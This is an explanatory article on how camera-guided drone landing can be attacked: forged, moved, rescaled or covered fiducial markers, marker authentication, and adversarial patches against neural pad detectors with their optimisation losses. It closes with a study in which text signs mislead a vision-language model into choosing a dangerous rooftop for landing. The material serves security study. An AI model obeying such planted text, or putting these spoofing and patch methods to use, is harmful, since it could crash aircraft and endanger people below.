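# Adversarial attacks on camera-guided drone landing, and what they imply for runway approach

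## How does a drone land on a pad or marker using a camera?

Precision landing is the automatic landing of a drone within centimetres or decimetres of a chosen point. The drone usually gets close to that point by satellite navigation and finishes the landing with a sensor pointed at the ground, either a camera that detects a printed marker or painted pad or an infrared sensor that detects a beacon. Drones that recharge in an unattended box, or that return to a vehicle or a ship, depend on precision landing. An attacker who can alter the scene below the drone, the image data or the software that interprets it may be able to change where the drone lands. Similar concerns apply to crewed aircraft that use cameras to detect a runway from kilometres away. Few researchers have attacked landing itself, and much of the evidence comes from other aerial tasks.

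### Why satellite positioning is too coarse

Springer, Guðmundsson and Kyas (2024), in *A Precision Drone Landing System using Visual and IR Fiducial Markers*, put typical GPS error at 1 m or more. An error that size is harmless in open air, but close to the ground it can put the drone into a wall or half off the pad. Real-time kinematic (RTK) positioning reduces the error by correcting the satellite fix with data from a base station, but not every landing site has it. A satellite fix also contains no information about obstacles. MAVLink's *Landing Target Protocol* is a message format that lets an onboard vision computer report a pad's position to the autopilot. It contrasts GPS accuracy of several metres with the centimetres that a landing-target system might reach.

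GPS error can also change over time. In *Towards Robust Autonomous Landing Systems*, Schroder, Deng and colleagues (2025) flew a small quadcopter outdoors and saw its GPS position drift, probably because of poor weather. The receiver's dilution of precision, a measure of how well the arrangement of the satellites fixes a position, had stayed between 2 and 8. The drift put false points into the drone's obstacle map and sometimes left it with no valid path.

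### One landing, from search to touchdown

The documentation for PX4 and ArduPilot, two widely used open-source autopilots, describes what happens once the drone is near the pad.

The drone first searches for the pad or marker. The system that Springer and colleagues built holds its camera still, pointing forward and down, then turns the drone slowly clockwise while the camera tilts down and up. Schroder and colleagues have the drone fly a spiral instead. In PX4's *Precision Landing*, the operator chooses between two modes. In "required" mode, a drone that sees no target climbs to a set altitude and looks again, and after a timeout it lands normally where it is. In "opportunistic" mode, it lands normally at once if it sees no target.

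A drone may check a detection over several frames before it starts to land. The one that Schroder's group built hovers while it collects detections, and starts to land only if they pass a threshold. Otherwise it goes back to searching. A stricter threshold leads to fewer landings on the wrong thing but more aborted attempts, and the group chose to accept more aborted attempts.

PX4 next aligns the drone with the target, holding altitude and moving sideways until the horizontal offset falls below a limit, 0.2 m by default. The drone then descends and keeps correcting its position. If the target stays out of sight for too long (more than five seconds by default), the drone searches again in required mode or lands normally in opportunistic mode. ArduPilot's *Precision Landing and Loiter* lists three responses to a lost target: carry on with an ordinary landing, climb and retry a set number of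 times before landing anyway, or retry and then hover. The last option suits landings on boats, where an ordinary landing might end in the water.

Below a final-approach height (0.1 m by default), a drone running PX4 keeps descending whether or not it still sees the target. ArduPilot has a similar minimum height. Springer's drone "commits" to landing once the camera has zoomed out far enough and the pad looks large enough in the image, and it makes no sideways corrections after that. Its landings started from as far as 168 m away horizontally and 102 m up, and ended on average 0.19 m from the target.

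### From pixels to position

A fiducial marker is a printed pattern of known size that carries an identity number and lets a camera compute its position relative to the marker. The two common families, ArUco and AprilTag, are squares with a dark border around a grid of black and white cells, where each cell represents one bit.

*Unveiling the Potential of iMarkers* (Tourani, Avşar and colleagues, 2026) summarises how the ArUco software finds a marker. The software first applies adaptive thresholding, which turns the image black and white by comparing each pixel with its surroundings, so a gradual change of light across the pad matters little. It then traces the outlines of the resulting shapes, approximates them by polygons and keeps those with four corners. AprilTag instead finds four-sided shapes using brightness gradients and straight line segments. Most four-sided shapes in a real scene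 are objects such as windows and paving slabs, which both systems still have to discard.

To identify a marker, the detector corrects the perspective so that the square appears head-on, divides it into cells and reads each cell as 0 or 1 from its average brightness or its central pixel. It then compares the resulting code, in all four rotations, with a dictionary of valid markers. Other square objects, such as paving slabs, rarely match. Designers choose the codes so that any two have a large Hamming distance, which is the number of bits in which they differ. In AprilTag's 16h5 dictionary, the codes have 16 bits and any two differ in at least five, so a decoder can correct up to two misread bits without confusing one marker with another.

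The software then uses the four corners to calculate the camera's pose, which is its position and orientation relative to the marker. Using the marker's size and the way the lens projects points onto the image, it solves for the pose that would put the corners at the pixels where it found them. The position is reliable, but the orientation can be ambiguous because two different tilts may produce almost the same image.

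Distance follows from similar triangles. A marker of side l at distance Z fills the same angle as its image, l_px pixels wide, at the focal length f, which is also in pixels. Hence

Z = f·l / l_px

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 0.5 m marker that spans 50 pixels is 1,000 × 0.5 / 50 = 10 m away. If its centre is 100 pixels to the right of the image centre, the marker is 10 × 100 / 1,000 = 1 m to the right. At this distance, each pixel covers 1 cm of ground, which is called the ground sample distance.

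The formula also shows where the measurement is weak. At 10 m, a one-pixel error in the marker's width shifts the computed distance by about 20 cm, while a one-pixel error in its centre shifts the sideways position by only 1 cm. At 40 m the marker spans 12.5 pixels. A marker with a 4 × 4 grid and a border one cell wide is six cells across, so each cell gets about two pixels, which is hardly enough to read. The computed distance is wrong if l does not match the marker's real size. A 0.25 m copy seen from 5 m also spans 50 pixels, and software set for the larger size will compute 10 m.

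### Keeping the marker in view

At half a metre, the same marker would span 1,000 pixels and could overflow the frame. A single marker therefore can't be read from too far away, where its cells blur together, or from too close, where its border leaves the frame. A landing drone may encounter both problems, so the usual solution is to put small markers inside large ones.

*Recursive ArUco Markers* (Muñoz-Salinas, Romero-Ramirez and Garrido-Jurado, 2026) compares several ways to put small markers inside a big one. Embedded ArUco places one small marker in the middle, and Fractal markers nest several. Both fail if something covers the centre. Harco markers put the small ones in the white cells of the big one, which permits only a few levels and gives the marker a different identity number at each scale. Muñoz-Salinas and colleagues propose putting a complete copy of the marker in every cell,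 with the colours inverted in the black cells, and leaving a rim of the original colour around each copy. The detector samples only the rim to read a cell. A 4 × 4 marker nested two levels deep contains 1 + 16 + 256 = 273 markers, all with the same number, so a drone can recognise its own pad from any fragment large enough to decode.

In simulated 4K images of 1 m markers, at distances from 0.5 to 100 m and angles up to 80 degrees, a plain ArUco marker was detectable from 79% of the viewpoints, the recursive marker from 48% and the Fractal marker from 28%. The plain marker failed at close range, though, where a landing drone needs it. Seen from straight above, the recursive marker was detectable out to about 63 m and the Fractal marker to about 32 m. Muñoz-Salinas and colleagues also scattered black and white specks over the images. The recursive marker remained readable in every trial with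 up to 30% of the image covered, while detection of plain markers fell sharply at 5 to 10%. They counted any readable copy, at any level, as a success, and the specks were small and random, so the test is more relevant to dirt and wear than to deliberate covering.

Software can also help guide the drone through the last metres. PX4's *Vision Target Estimator (VTE)*, an experimental module that is off by default, combines marker detections with satellite positions. While both are available, it estimates the offset between them. If the marker drops out of view near the ground, the module applies that offset to the satellite position to keep guiding the drone towards the pad. This makes the landing more robust to blur and partial covering of the marker, but a wrong marker reading that passed the module's outlier check could distort the offset and keep affecting the descent after the marker was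 out of view.

### Learned detectors and infrared beacons

The marker pipeline follows fixed, hand-written steps. A learned detector is a neural network trained on images to find a pad, marker or runway, and it typically returns a box around the object with a confidence score. It can find the object despite glare, shadow and partial covering that make the hand-written steps fail. Schroder and colleagues began with the standard ArUco detector in OpenCV, a free vision library, then switched to a network from the YOLO family of real-time object detectors. They trained it on simulated scenes with varied weather, height and viewing angle. In simulation, the share of missed markers fell from 4% to between 2% and 2.7%. Their network does not estimate the marker's orientation.

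The effect on landings is less clear. Failures from poor landing rose from 4% of all flights to 9.3% with the first YOLO version, and Schroder's group blamed the change of detector. But that version also hit fewer obstacles, so more flights reached the landing stage. Among flights without a collision, poor landings rose from 14% to 18%, then fell to 13% in a third version that kept YOLO and changed the path planning. The new detector may have made landings worse at first, but by much less than the figures for all flights suggest.

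A neural network can also learn to find a pad that has no code on it. *Development and Testing for Perception Based Autonomous Landing of a Long-Range QuadPlane* (2025) describes a YOLO pad detector for a winged drone with lifting rotors. The detector runs on a small onboard computer and is meant for places without GPS. Full-scale field tests were still to come when the paper was written.

Infrared beacons avoid image recognition almost entirely. The IR-LOCK sensor, a modified hobby camera, reports the direction of a bright infrared source on the pad, and the autopilot multiplies that direction by the height from a rangefinder to get the offset. PX4 gives the accuracy as roughly 10 cm. According to ArduPilot's *IR-LOCK Precision Landing System*, the best of the compatible beacons works in all lighting, out to 15 m. ArduPilot's *Landmark Precision Landing System*, which pairs a camera with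 a fiducial target, is advertised as accurate to the centimetre level. The 0.19 m that Springer's group measured over complete landings suggests that such figures may describe the accuracy of the sensor better than that of the landing.

Many beacons also carry no identifying information, so any strong infrared source might be mistaken for a landing pad, as Springer and colleagues point out. To address this, they made AprilTags that an infrared camera can read. One is heated, and the other is unpowered, with reflective parts that stand out because the sky is colder than the ground.

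### Which drones in service use printed markers

Docking stations use visual markers to guide landing. Skydio's *Dock for X10* describes a visual fiducial system on the landing surface. According to DJI's *FAQ* for the Dock 2, the drone lands precisely by combining RTK satellite positioning with recognition of positioning markers. The newer Dock 3 has markers on the inside of the cover as well as on the pad, according to *How is the precision landing of DJI Dock 3's aircraft achieved?*, an answer page from the dealer heliguy. DJI treats lookalike shapes as a hazard even without an attacker, and its Dock 3 manual tells installers to keep white rectangles, white triangles and H patterns at least 5 m from the dock to avoid false detections.

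Home delivery looks different. Yao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Marker Search for Autonomous Drone Landing in Diverse Urban Environments*, call marker-based landing widely used in both delivery and return-to-base systems, but two large operators do not land at the customer's address at all. Amazon's drone hovers about 13 feet (4 m) up, checks that the area is clear and drops the box. Earlier Amazon models needed a QR code on the ground and the current MK30 does not, Retail Insight Network reports. Wing, the delivery company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, lowers packages on a tether from about 25 feet (8 m), as it explains in Wing's *Our commitment to a safer way to deliver*. The drone chooses the spot with learned vision models that label roads, trees and other objects below, according to Wing's *Do delivery drones have cameras?*

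Wing's aircraft return to charging pads between missions. *Geo-Fiducials for UAV Navigation* (Jones, Jourdan and Roberts, 2022), a patent application from the company, describes a storage facility with a charging pad and several fiducial markers, each linked to a stored position. The application is evidence of a design, not of what the fleet uses today. For these two operators, an attack on a printed marker could therefore matter at the base, if anywhere, while an attack on a learned detector could matter at the delivery site.

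### The vocabulary of attacks

An adversarial patch is a pattern that an attacker computes to make a neural network err when the pattern appears in the scene. A backdoor, or Trojan, is a fault that an attacker plants in a network during training and that a chosen visual trigger later activates. A white-box attack requires knowledge of the network's internal parameters, while a black-box attack does not. A digital attack changes the image data after the camera captures it, while a physical attack changes the scene itself.

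The classical marker pipeline uses no trained network, so it has no learned behavior for patches or backdoors to exploit. The simplest way to mislead it is to put a valid marker in the wrong place or to spoil the real one.

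## How can a printed marker be forged, moved or damaged, and can it be authenticated?

Anyone with a printer can make a fiducial marker. The ArUco and AprilTag dictionaries are public, and a detector accepts any square whose cells match an entry, so a photocopy of a landing pad's marker decodes exactly as the original does. The identity number distinguishes one marker from another but does not prove who put it there. A bigger dictionary would not help, because an attacker needs only the one code in use, and anyone who can see the pad can photograph it.

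Schwartz, Geng and colleagues (2021), in *Linking Physical Objects to Their Digital Twins via Fiducial Markers*, point out that a fiducial marker's pattern has no room for an integrity checksum or similar safeguard. They expected markers in public places to attract the attacks that QR codes already suffer, such as a false code stuck over the real one, but they found no published research on tampering with fiducial markers. The argument that markers are easy to abuse rests mostly on how the detectors work and on measurements that researchers made for other reasons.

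### What the codes protect against

The codes do protect against accidental misreading. The popular AprilTag family 36h11 is named for its 36-bit codes, any two of which differ in at least 11 bits (Springer, *Computational methods for autonomous multirotor drone landing*, doctoral thesis). Thirty-six bits allow about 69 billion patterns. Designers can make the codes this different because they use only a small share of those patterns (Li, 2025, *Adjustable AprilTags For Identity Secured Tasks*). The difference lets the software correct up to five misread cells in a 36h11 marker.

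The drawback of error correction is that each extra bit corrected makes the software accept more patterns that are not markers. AprilTag 24h10, a small family that Springer generated, has 18 codes of 24 bits. Counting all four rotations, a random pattern matches one of them about once in 233,000 tries. The chance rises to about one in 770 if the software corrects up to two bits, and to one in 18 if it corrects up to four.

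Tests suggest that detectors can mistake other things for a marker, although Li writes that false detections normally have no chance of occurring. *GARL* (2023), which describes a method of searching for failures in marker-based landing systems, reports a real-world trial in which the system mistook a person in a black hoodie for the ArUco marker. In Tourani and colleagues' tests in dim light, background grids and nets were mistaken for printed markers in 3 of 18 frames at 15 lux and 8 of 18 at 5 lux or less.

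The distance between codes does not protect against a deliberate copy, because the copy has no wrong bits for the software to correct or reject.

### Duplicates and displaced markers

An attacker can add a duplicate marker, move the real one, replace it with one of the wrong size, or cover or alter it. These four forms of tampering affect the landing differently.

Suppose a duplicate marker lies two metres from the genuine pad. The detector returns two markers with the same number and computes a correct pose for each. The drone's choice between them depends on how its software handles duplicates, a case the designer may never have considered. The software might take the first marker in the list, or the largest, and might switch between them as the drone moves. While both markers are in view, the duplication is easy to detect because a number that should appear once appears twice. This check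 is harder with nested designs such as the recursive ArUco marker, which contains 273 copies of the same number. The software would have to test whether each copy is where the pattern should put it.

If the attacker also covers the original marker, that warning disappears and the effect is the same as moving the original. The marker's code, size and computed pose are all correct, but the landing point is displaced by the same distance as the marker.

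Useful landing systems depend on drones following a marker wherever it goes, so no hostile experiment is needed to confirm that they do. In *Precision Landing of a UAV on a Moving Platform for Outdoor Applications* (2022), the drone tracks groups of markers in three sizes on a moving platform until it touches down. In *Autonomous Drone Landing with Fiducial Markers and a Gimbal-Mounted Camera* (Springer and Kyas, 2022), a small quadcopter started 2.5 m from the pad, facing away from it, and the control software guided it to the pad using only the camera's measurements of the marker.

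*Dynamic Markers* (2017) notes that someone could also steer a drone's heading by rotating the displayed marker. In the paper's test, a quadcopter landed 3.5 cm from the centre of a marker on a screen. The screen first showed a circular pattern with no usable heading, then an ArUco marker, and the drone turned to line up as soon as the picture changed. The screen and the drone were working together in that test, but the drone had no way to distinguish a helpful change from a hostile one.

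A drone needs an independent record of where a marker should be to detect that it has been moved. Ordinary satellite positioning, with an error of a metre or more, can reveal a ten-metre shift but not a half-metre one, which is enough to put a drone partly off a small pad. RTK positioning could reveal the smaller shift, provided that the operator had surveyed the pad and the software compared the marker's surveyed position with its measured one.

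### A copy of the wrong size

A copy of the wrong size leaves the landing point alone and upsets the approach instead. The software computes distance from the side length l that it has on file. If the real side length is L, both the distance Z and the sideways offset X come out wrong by the same factor:

Z_computed = Z · l / L

X_computed = X · l / L

If a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels is 10 m from a 0.75 m copy of a 0.5 m marker, the copy spans 1,000 × 0.75 / 10 = 75 pixels in the image. Software set for the 0.5 m marker then computes a distance of 1,000 × 0.5 / 75 = 6.67 m. If the copy is also 2 m to one side, its centre appears 200 pixels from the centre of the image, and the software computes an offset of 6.67 × 200 / 1,000 = 1.33 m.

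The direction to the marker is still correct, since 1.33 / 6.67 and 2 / 10 are both 0.2. A drone that steers until the computed offset is zero still ends up over the marker, because the computed offset is two-thirds of the true offset and is zero only when the true offset is zero.

During the descent, each sideways correction is only two-thirds as strong as it should be, so the drone takes longer to line up. By default, PX4 starts the descent once the computed offset is within 0.2 m, which would allow a true offset of 0.3 m.

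A copy that is too small could cause more trouble, because a half-size copy doubles every computed offset and the drone corrects twice as hard. In the system that Springer and Kyas flew, half a second to two seconds passed between an image and the resulting command. With that much delay, doubled corrections could make a drone swing from side to side. The computed height also doubles, so a drone that should slow down at 1 m would slow down at 0.5 m. These figures follow from the geometry, and how badly a particular drone would behave depends on its controller.

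An independent rangefinder can reveal the wrong scale. In the example, it reads 10 m while the marker-based estimate is 6.7 m, and a one-pixel error in the marker's width would explain only about 9 cm of that gap. The gap shrinks to 33 cm when the drone is 1 m up, but the ratio stays at 1.5 throughout the descent, so the ratio is the better check. The software has to allow for a raised pad, because a rangefinder measures the distance to whatever is directly below the drone. The check is also less useful against someone who can alter the image data, since *Stealthy Perception-based Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2023) derives a position and size for the fake marker that both fit a chosen false position.

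Another option is not to use the marker's size. Springer's landing method steers mainly by the angle to the pad, using the marker's position in the image and the camera's direction, so an operator can change the pad's size without reconfiguring the drone. Size can still matter at the end of the landing, because the drone that Springer and colleagues flew stops making sideways corrections once the pad looks large enough. A copy 1.5 times too big would end those corrections at 1.5 times the intended distance.

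### Covered and altered markers

Covering a marker takes less skill than forging one. Pritts, Sauer and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of covering markers in *BlobBoards*. They photographed panels of small markers from 1 to 3 m away and digitally masked one corner of each marker, always cutting across its border. With nothing covered, the software found 74% of the AprilTags and 58% of the ArUco markers. With 10% of the area covered, it found 11% of the AprilTags and 23% of the ArUco markers. It found no AprilTags once 20% was covered and no ArUco markers once 30% was covered.

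The border is the weak point because both detectors first look for a four-sided outline. In Springer's simulated example, a slight obstruction extends into an AprilTag's black border, so the dark region no longer looks square and detection fails. A circular WhyCode marker remained detectable with the drone's shadow across its ring.

Covering a marker triggers the drone's usual response to a lost target, but does not by itself make the drone land where the attacker chooses. Partial covering could be worse if the software still found the marker but computed a bad pose. Among the few ArUco markers that Pritts and colleagues could still detect at 10% covering, the median error was 91 mm in position and 19 degrees in orientation, which is large for markers only 4 to 12 cm wide.

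Pritts and colleagues propose an alternative, the BlobBoard, which is a dense field of soft dark dots in many sizes. The software recognises the arrangement of the dots and needs no border, so it found 69% of the boards when half of each was covered. It took about two seconds per image on a desktop graphics card, compared with 0.11 seconds for AprilTag on an ordinary processor, though each image was large and contained 30 boards. Such a delay would hardly be practical during descent. The design also doesn't prevent forgery, because a good photocopy has the same dots.

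An attacker can also alter a marker so that it decodes as a different one. Schwartz and colleagues note that anyone can blacken a white cell or whiten a black one. In the 36h11 family, if the software corrects five errors, an attacker would have to change at least six cells to turn one code into another. Chance misreadings are very unlikely to produce that change, but an attacker could easily make it with six patches of paint or tape. The drone might then reject its own pad or, at a site with several pads, go to the wrong one. Schwartz and colleagues based this argument on the markers' design and did not test it on a drone.

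### Why a flat marker can seem to flip

Some errors look like tampering but occur with genuine markers. A marker's image can fit two possible tilts, and this ambiguity is worst when the camera sees the marker almost face-on. The software can tell the two tilts apart only by perspective, which makes the nearer edge look longer. For a 0.5 m marker seen from 10 m with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a tilt of 10 degrees makes the nearer edge 50.2 pixels long and the farther edge 49.8. Because the difference is less than half a pixel, noise can make the software choose the wrong tilt.

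Choosing the wrong tilt for the marker does little harm if the camera is fixed to the drone, because the drone's sensors give the camera's direction and the software needs only the marker's position. But many drones carry the camera on a gimbal, a motorised mount that may not report its angle. The software may then use the marker's apparent tilt to work out where the drone is, and if the tilt flips, the estimated position jumps to the other side of the pad.

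*Evaluation of April Tag and WhyCode Fiducial Systems* (Springer and Kyas, 2022) measured how often this happens. Springer and Kyas recorded 33 videos of stationary 30 cm markers while moving the camera slowly. They counted a flip when the marker seemed to rotate faster than one radian (57 degrees) per second and, in the same frame, one of its computed coordinates jumped to roughly the opposite value. They then landed a real drone with each system. AprilTag 48h12 is a standard family with space for a smaller marker in its centre. WhyCode Ellipse uses extra image samples to choose between the two tilts, and WhyCode Multi works out the tilt from the positions of several markers.

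| Marker system | Mean share of flips | Detections per second | Successful landings |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhyCode Ellipse | 1.4% | 26.1 | 20 |
| AprilTag 48h12 | 2.6% | 16.3 | 20 |
| WhyCode, original | 5.6% | 26.2 | 20 |
| WhyCode Multi | 6.4% | 22.9 | 0 |
| AprilTag 24h10 | 16.1% | 16.2 | 20 |

AprilTag 24h10 flipped significantly more often than every other system. WhyCode Ellipse flipped significantly less often than every other system except AprilTag 48h12. The remaining differences could be due to chance.

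A marker's flip rate did not predict whether a drone could land on it. AprilTag 24h10 had the highest flip rate, yet the drone landed on it successfully 20 times. With WhyCode Multi, the drone overshot the pad every time, apparently because the position estimates depended heavily on the viewing angle. Springer and Kyas found that flips caused only minor disturbances, although in one landing the drone kept swinging around the pad. Most flips occurred almost directly above the pad, where the software ignored small offsets. The drone also flew slowly, with its commands capped at a fifth of their full range, so a faster drone might cope less well.

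A sudden change in tilt is poor evidence of tampering, because a 2.6% flip rate at 16 detections per second gives a false alarm about every two and a half seconds.

### Markers that ordinary cameras cannot see

A marker is harder to forge if it is made from something a printer cannot reproduce. The iMarkers that Tourani and colleagues developed consist of microscopic liquid-crystal spheres that reflect only light with one direction of circular polarisation, in a narrow band of wavelengths that can be infrared or ultraviolet. Two cameras photograph the same scene through filters chosen so that the spheres appear in only one image, and software subtracts one image from the other. Ordinary surfaces look the same in both images and cancel out, so a paper copy should vanish.

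That protection depends on subtracting the background. Tourani's group also built a simpler sensor, a single camera behind a fixed filter, that does not do this, so a printed pattern with enough contrast at the right wavelength might still pass as a marker.

iMarkers performed slightly worse than printed markers in range and accuracy. A 7 cm iMarker was readable from about as far away as a 6 cm printed marker, and its pose errors were 1.3 to 3.9% larger than those of a printed marker of the same size. Processing took 21 to 105 milliseconds per image, depending on the sensor. In a test modelled on drone landing, with 6 cm markers 1 m from the camera, an infrared iMarker under an infrared lamp was readable in 14 of 18 frames at 5 lux or less, compared with 1 of 18 for a printed marker. Drones would need the special camera, and some versions also need a lamp. The group designed iMarkers mainly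 to be unobtrusive and did not test them against forgeries.

Schwartz and colleagues, who proposed markers of this kind earlier, consider it practically impossible to alter one unnoticed. But they concede that someone with the equipment to make the markers could install fakes and cover the originals with an opaque coating. They suggest hiding a second pattern in the marker at another wavelength, or checking that a marker has the right neighbours. The neighbour check would expose a lone forgery but not a faithful copy of the whole group. They left a full security analysis to future work.

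### Markers with a physical fingerprint

The same material might make even a well-equipped forger's copy detectable. The spheres settle at random during manufacture, so no two markers have the same microscopic arrangement. In *Unclonable human-invisible machine vision markers leveraging the omnidirectional chiral Bragg diffraction* (2022), Agha, Geng and colleagues propose using the resulting optical pattern to distinguish an original from a fake. Such a pattern is called a physical unclonable function, meaning a feature that is easy to measure but, in practice, impossible to reproduce.

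The spheres are too small for a drone's camera to make out until the drone has almost landed. The hollow version is typically 0.1 to 0.3 mm across, and a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels must be 10 cm from the marker before one pixel covers 0.1 mm. Schwartz and colleagues suggest that a dedicated robot could inspect markers at regular intervals. This would eventually reveal a forgery, but a drone could land on the forged marker before the inspection.

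*Enhancing Urban UAV Operations with Multi-Dimensional Fiducial Markers* (2025), a licensing notice from Skysong Innovations, advertises an Arizona State University system designed for drones. Its markers are said to resist tampering, need no power supply and let a drone verify their identity. The notice mentions field tests but gives no results, and it does not explain the encoding or describe any attempt to forge a marker.

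### Markers that change

Li proposes displaying the marker on a screen. In Li's example, roadside cameras locate a bus by the AprilTag on its roof. If the cameras detect two tags with the same number, they alert the bus by radio. The bus then displays a new tag and sends the cameras the new tag's number, and the vehicle still showing the old tag is the impostor. An attacker with a screen could copy the new tag too, so Li synchronizes the bus and the cameras to change the tag and take the picture at an exact, prearranged moment, when a copy that lags even slightly will show the wrong tag.

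For landing, the pad would carry the screen and the drone would carry the camera. A printed copy would fail as soon as the picture changed, and a copy on a screen would fail if it lagged by more than the permitted delay. The pad would need power, a display readable in sunlight, a synchronised clock and a radio link that the attacker cannot imitate. A secure radio link can confirm that the right pad is nearby, but the drone would still need the changing picture to tell which of the squares in view belongs to that pad.

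Li reports no test, with or without an attacker. The landing in *Dynamic Markers* shows that the hardware is feasible, and *AprilTags 3D* (2020) describes robots with LCD screens that change their tags while remaining trackable. Amazon has patented a version for deliveries, *Electronic landing marker* (Harris, Peacock and colleagues, 2019). As the drone approaches, the display switches from a symbol meant for long distances to one that lets the drone and marker authenticate each other. The patent contains no security test.

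Authentication confirms a marker's identity but not its location. Someone could move the landing point without forging anything by putting a genuine screen or liquid-crystal marker in the road. An electronic marker, unlike a passive one, could detect that it had been moved and signal the drone to abort. The marker in Amazon's patent has sensors that check whether it is in the landing zone, and it can send an abort signal if an obstacle is in the way.

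## How can a neural network that detects landing pads be fooled?

A forged marker fools a rule-based detector by satisfying its rules. A learned detector uses millions of numerical weights instead of written rules, so an attacker looks for a pattern that makes it produce the wrong output.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's output is. A white-box attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and uses software to adjust the pixels of a patch until the network makes the error the attacker wants. The attacker might want to hide the real pad, create a false one or shift the pad's estimated position, and each goal needs its own loss.

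### Hiding, creating and shifting a pad

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, attacked YOLO v2, an early member of the YOLO family. It divides an image into a 19 × 19 grid and proposes five boxes per cell, or 1,805 in all. Each box has a position, a confidence that it contains any object, and a probability for each class of object. The group worked with stop signs. For a pad, their hiding loss would be

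J_hide = max over all boxes b of P_b(pad)

where P_b(pad) is the probability that box b contains a pad. Minimising the largest value pushes down every box, and the pad disappears once that value is below the detection threshold. A patterned poster over a stop sign hid it in 85.6% of video frames indoors and 72.5% outdoors, as the camera approached from 30 feet (9 m). Like covering a marker, hiding a pad would not let the attacker choose where the drone lands.

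A false pad could do that, and it needs only one convincing box. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, used a loss of this form:

J_create = (1 − C_b) + β · Σ_j (p_b,j − y_j)²

Here b is the box at the patch's position, C_b is the network's confidence that the box contains an object, and p_b,j is the probability of class j. The target y_j is 1 for a pad and 0 for every other class, and β sets the weight of the second term. The loss is smallest when the network outputs full confidence that the box contains an object and that the object is a pad.

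To shift the pad's estimated position, the attacker would minimise the distance between the position q that the network reports and a chosen false position q*:

J_shift = ‖q − q*‖

In *Flying Adversarial Patches*, Hanfeld, Höhne and colleagues (2023) used this loss to attack a network that helps a small drone follow a person. They wanted the network to locate the person 1 m ahead and 1 m to the left or right. One patch served both targets, but it had to appear in a different part of the image for each, so they proposed carrying it on a second drone. They tested the attack on recorded images, not in flight.

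A patch on the ground cannot move around the image in that way. To hold a false landing point as the drone descends, it also has to cause an error in pixels that grows at the same rate as the pad's image. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a false landing point 0.5 m from the pad is 50 pixels away from it in the image at a height of 10 m, and 500 pixels away at 1 m. If the error stayed at 50 pixels, the matching distance on the ground would shrink from 0.5 m to 5 cm, and the drone would drift back over the real pad.

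### One patch for many views

A pattern computed for a single photograph often stops working when the camera moves or the light changes. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, addressed this with expectation over transformation, which optimises the pattern for many random views at once. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, applied the method to patches. With any of the three losses above as J, the objective is

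p* = argmin over p of E[ J( f( A(p, x, l, t) ), y* ) ]

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out:

- p is the patch, and x is a background photograph drawn at random from a collection.
- l is a random location in the photograph, and t is a random change to the patch's size, angle or brightness.
- A applies the change t and pastes the patch into the photograph at l.
- f is the network with its weights fixed, and y* is the output that the attacker wants.
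- E is the average over many random choices of x, l and t, and argmin selects the patch p* with the lowest average loss.

The software draws a batch of random views, calculates how each pixel of the patch affects the average loss, adjusts the pixels slightly and repeats. For printed patterns, Eykholt's group added a penalty for colours that a printer cannot reproduce and another for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The smoother patterns worked from farther away.

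A computed pattern can fool a neural network from many viewpoints. Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with such a pattern on its surface and photographed it 100 times from various viewpoints. A standard image classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of the photographs.

### Why landing strains the method

A pattern made with expectation over transformation may not work outside the range of views that the attacker chose. A wider range generally requires a stronger pattern, and if the range is too wide, no pattern works. In the turtle experiment, the simulated camera distance varied only from 2.5 to 3.0 units, a factor of 1.2. Hanfeld's group let the size of their patch vary by a factor of 1.7. By comparison, a pad's image grows by a factor of 40 during a descent from 40 m to 1 m.

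At 40 m, a 0.5 m pad spans about 12 pixels, too few to show a fine pattern. Eykholt and colleagues found that their patterns failed when the camera could make out only the sign's shape, general colour and lettering. Close to the ground, part of the patch may leave the frame. The detector's response also changes with height, because newer YOLO versions have separate outputs for small, medium and large objects. A patch meant to hide a pad has to suppress all of these outputs, while one meant to create a false pad has to trigger only one.

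Zhao's group measured the effect of distance with a stop sign and a phone camera. Their hiding patterns worked in 89% of frames at 20 to 25 m but only 70% at 10 to 15 m, because the detector recognises a nearby sign more easily. The patterns also worked less often head-on (60%) than at an angle of 60 degrees (83%), and a drone above a pad sees it head-on. Their false stop sign, a 60 cm poster, worked better at close range. On a cloudy day it worked in over 98% of frames at 5 to 10 m, and head-on it stayed above 80% out to 25 m. In bright sun its success rate fell quickly beyond 15 m.

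If pads behave like stop signs, the detector would tend to find a hidden pad again as the drone descends, while a false pad would become more convincing. The false pad would therefore be the greater concern for landing, although it would first have to attract the drone from a distance.

To cover more distances, Zhao and colleagues nested one pattern inside another. The whole poster affects the detector from far away, and the centre does so from nearby. Designers of landing markers put small markers inside large ones for the same reason. In aerial work, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *The Vanishing-Truth Patch* that existing patches still often lose their effect as the size of the target changes. They propose a single patch, optimised across sizes, to hide objects from aerial surveillance.

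Some features of landing also help an attacker. The pad is flat and stays in one place, and the drone approaches it from above, so the attacker could photograph the site and optimise the patch for that background alone. The patch would still have to work at any rotation, because the drone may arrive facing any direction.

### The nearest published attack

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published patch attack on a landing-pad detector. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (Ghazanfari, Sharifi and colleagues, 2026) summarizes threats to cameras and lists patches that hide aircraft, but none aimed at pads. Researchers have done more work on patches for vehicles seen from the air, including *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026).

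The attack most relevant to landing uses readable text. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) attacked vision-language models, which take images and text as input and output text. In their scenario, a drone has to make an emergency landing and uses the model to decide which of two rooftops is safe. The attacker puts a sign on the dangerous one. This black-box attack requires only the model's outputs and knowledge of its instructions. Software tries different wordings and colours and keeps the combinations that work.

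The signs made GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, choose the dangerous roof in 72.75% of the images used to design them and 71.38% of new images. Without a sign, it never chose that roof. The wording mattered more than the colours. Good wording in plain colours succeeded 25.5% of the time, compared with 6.3% for poor wording in optimised colours.

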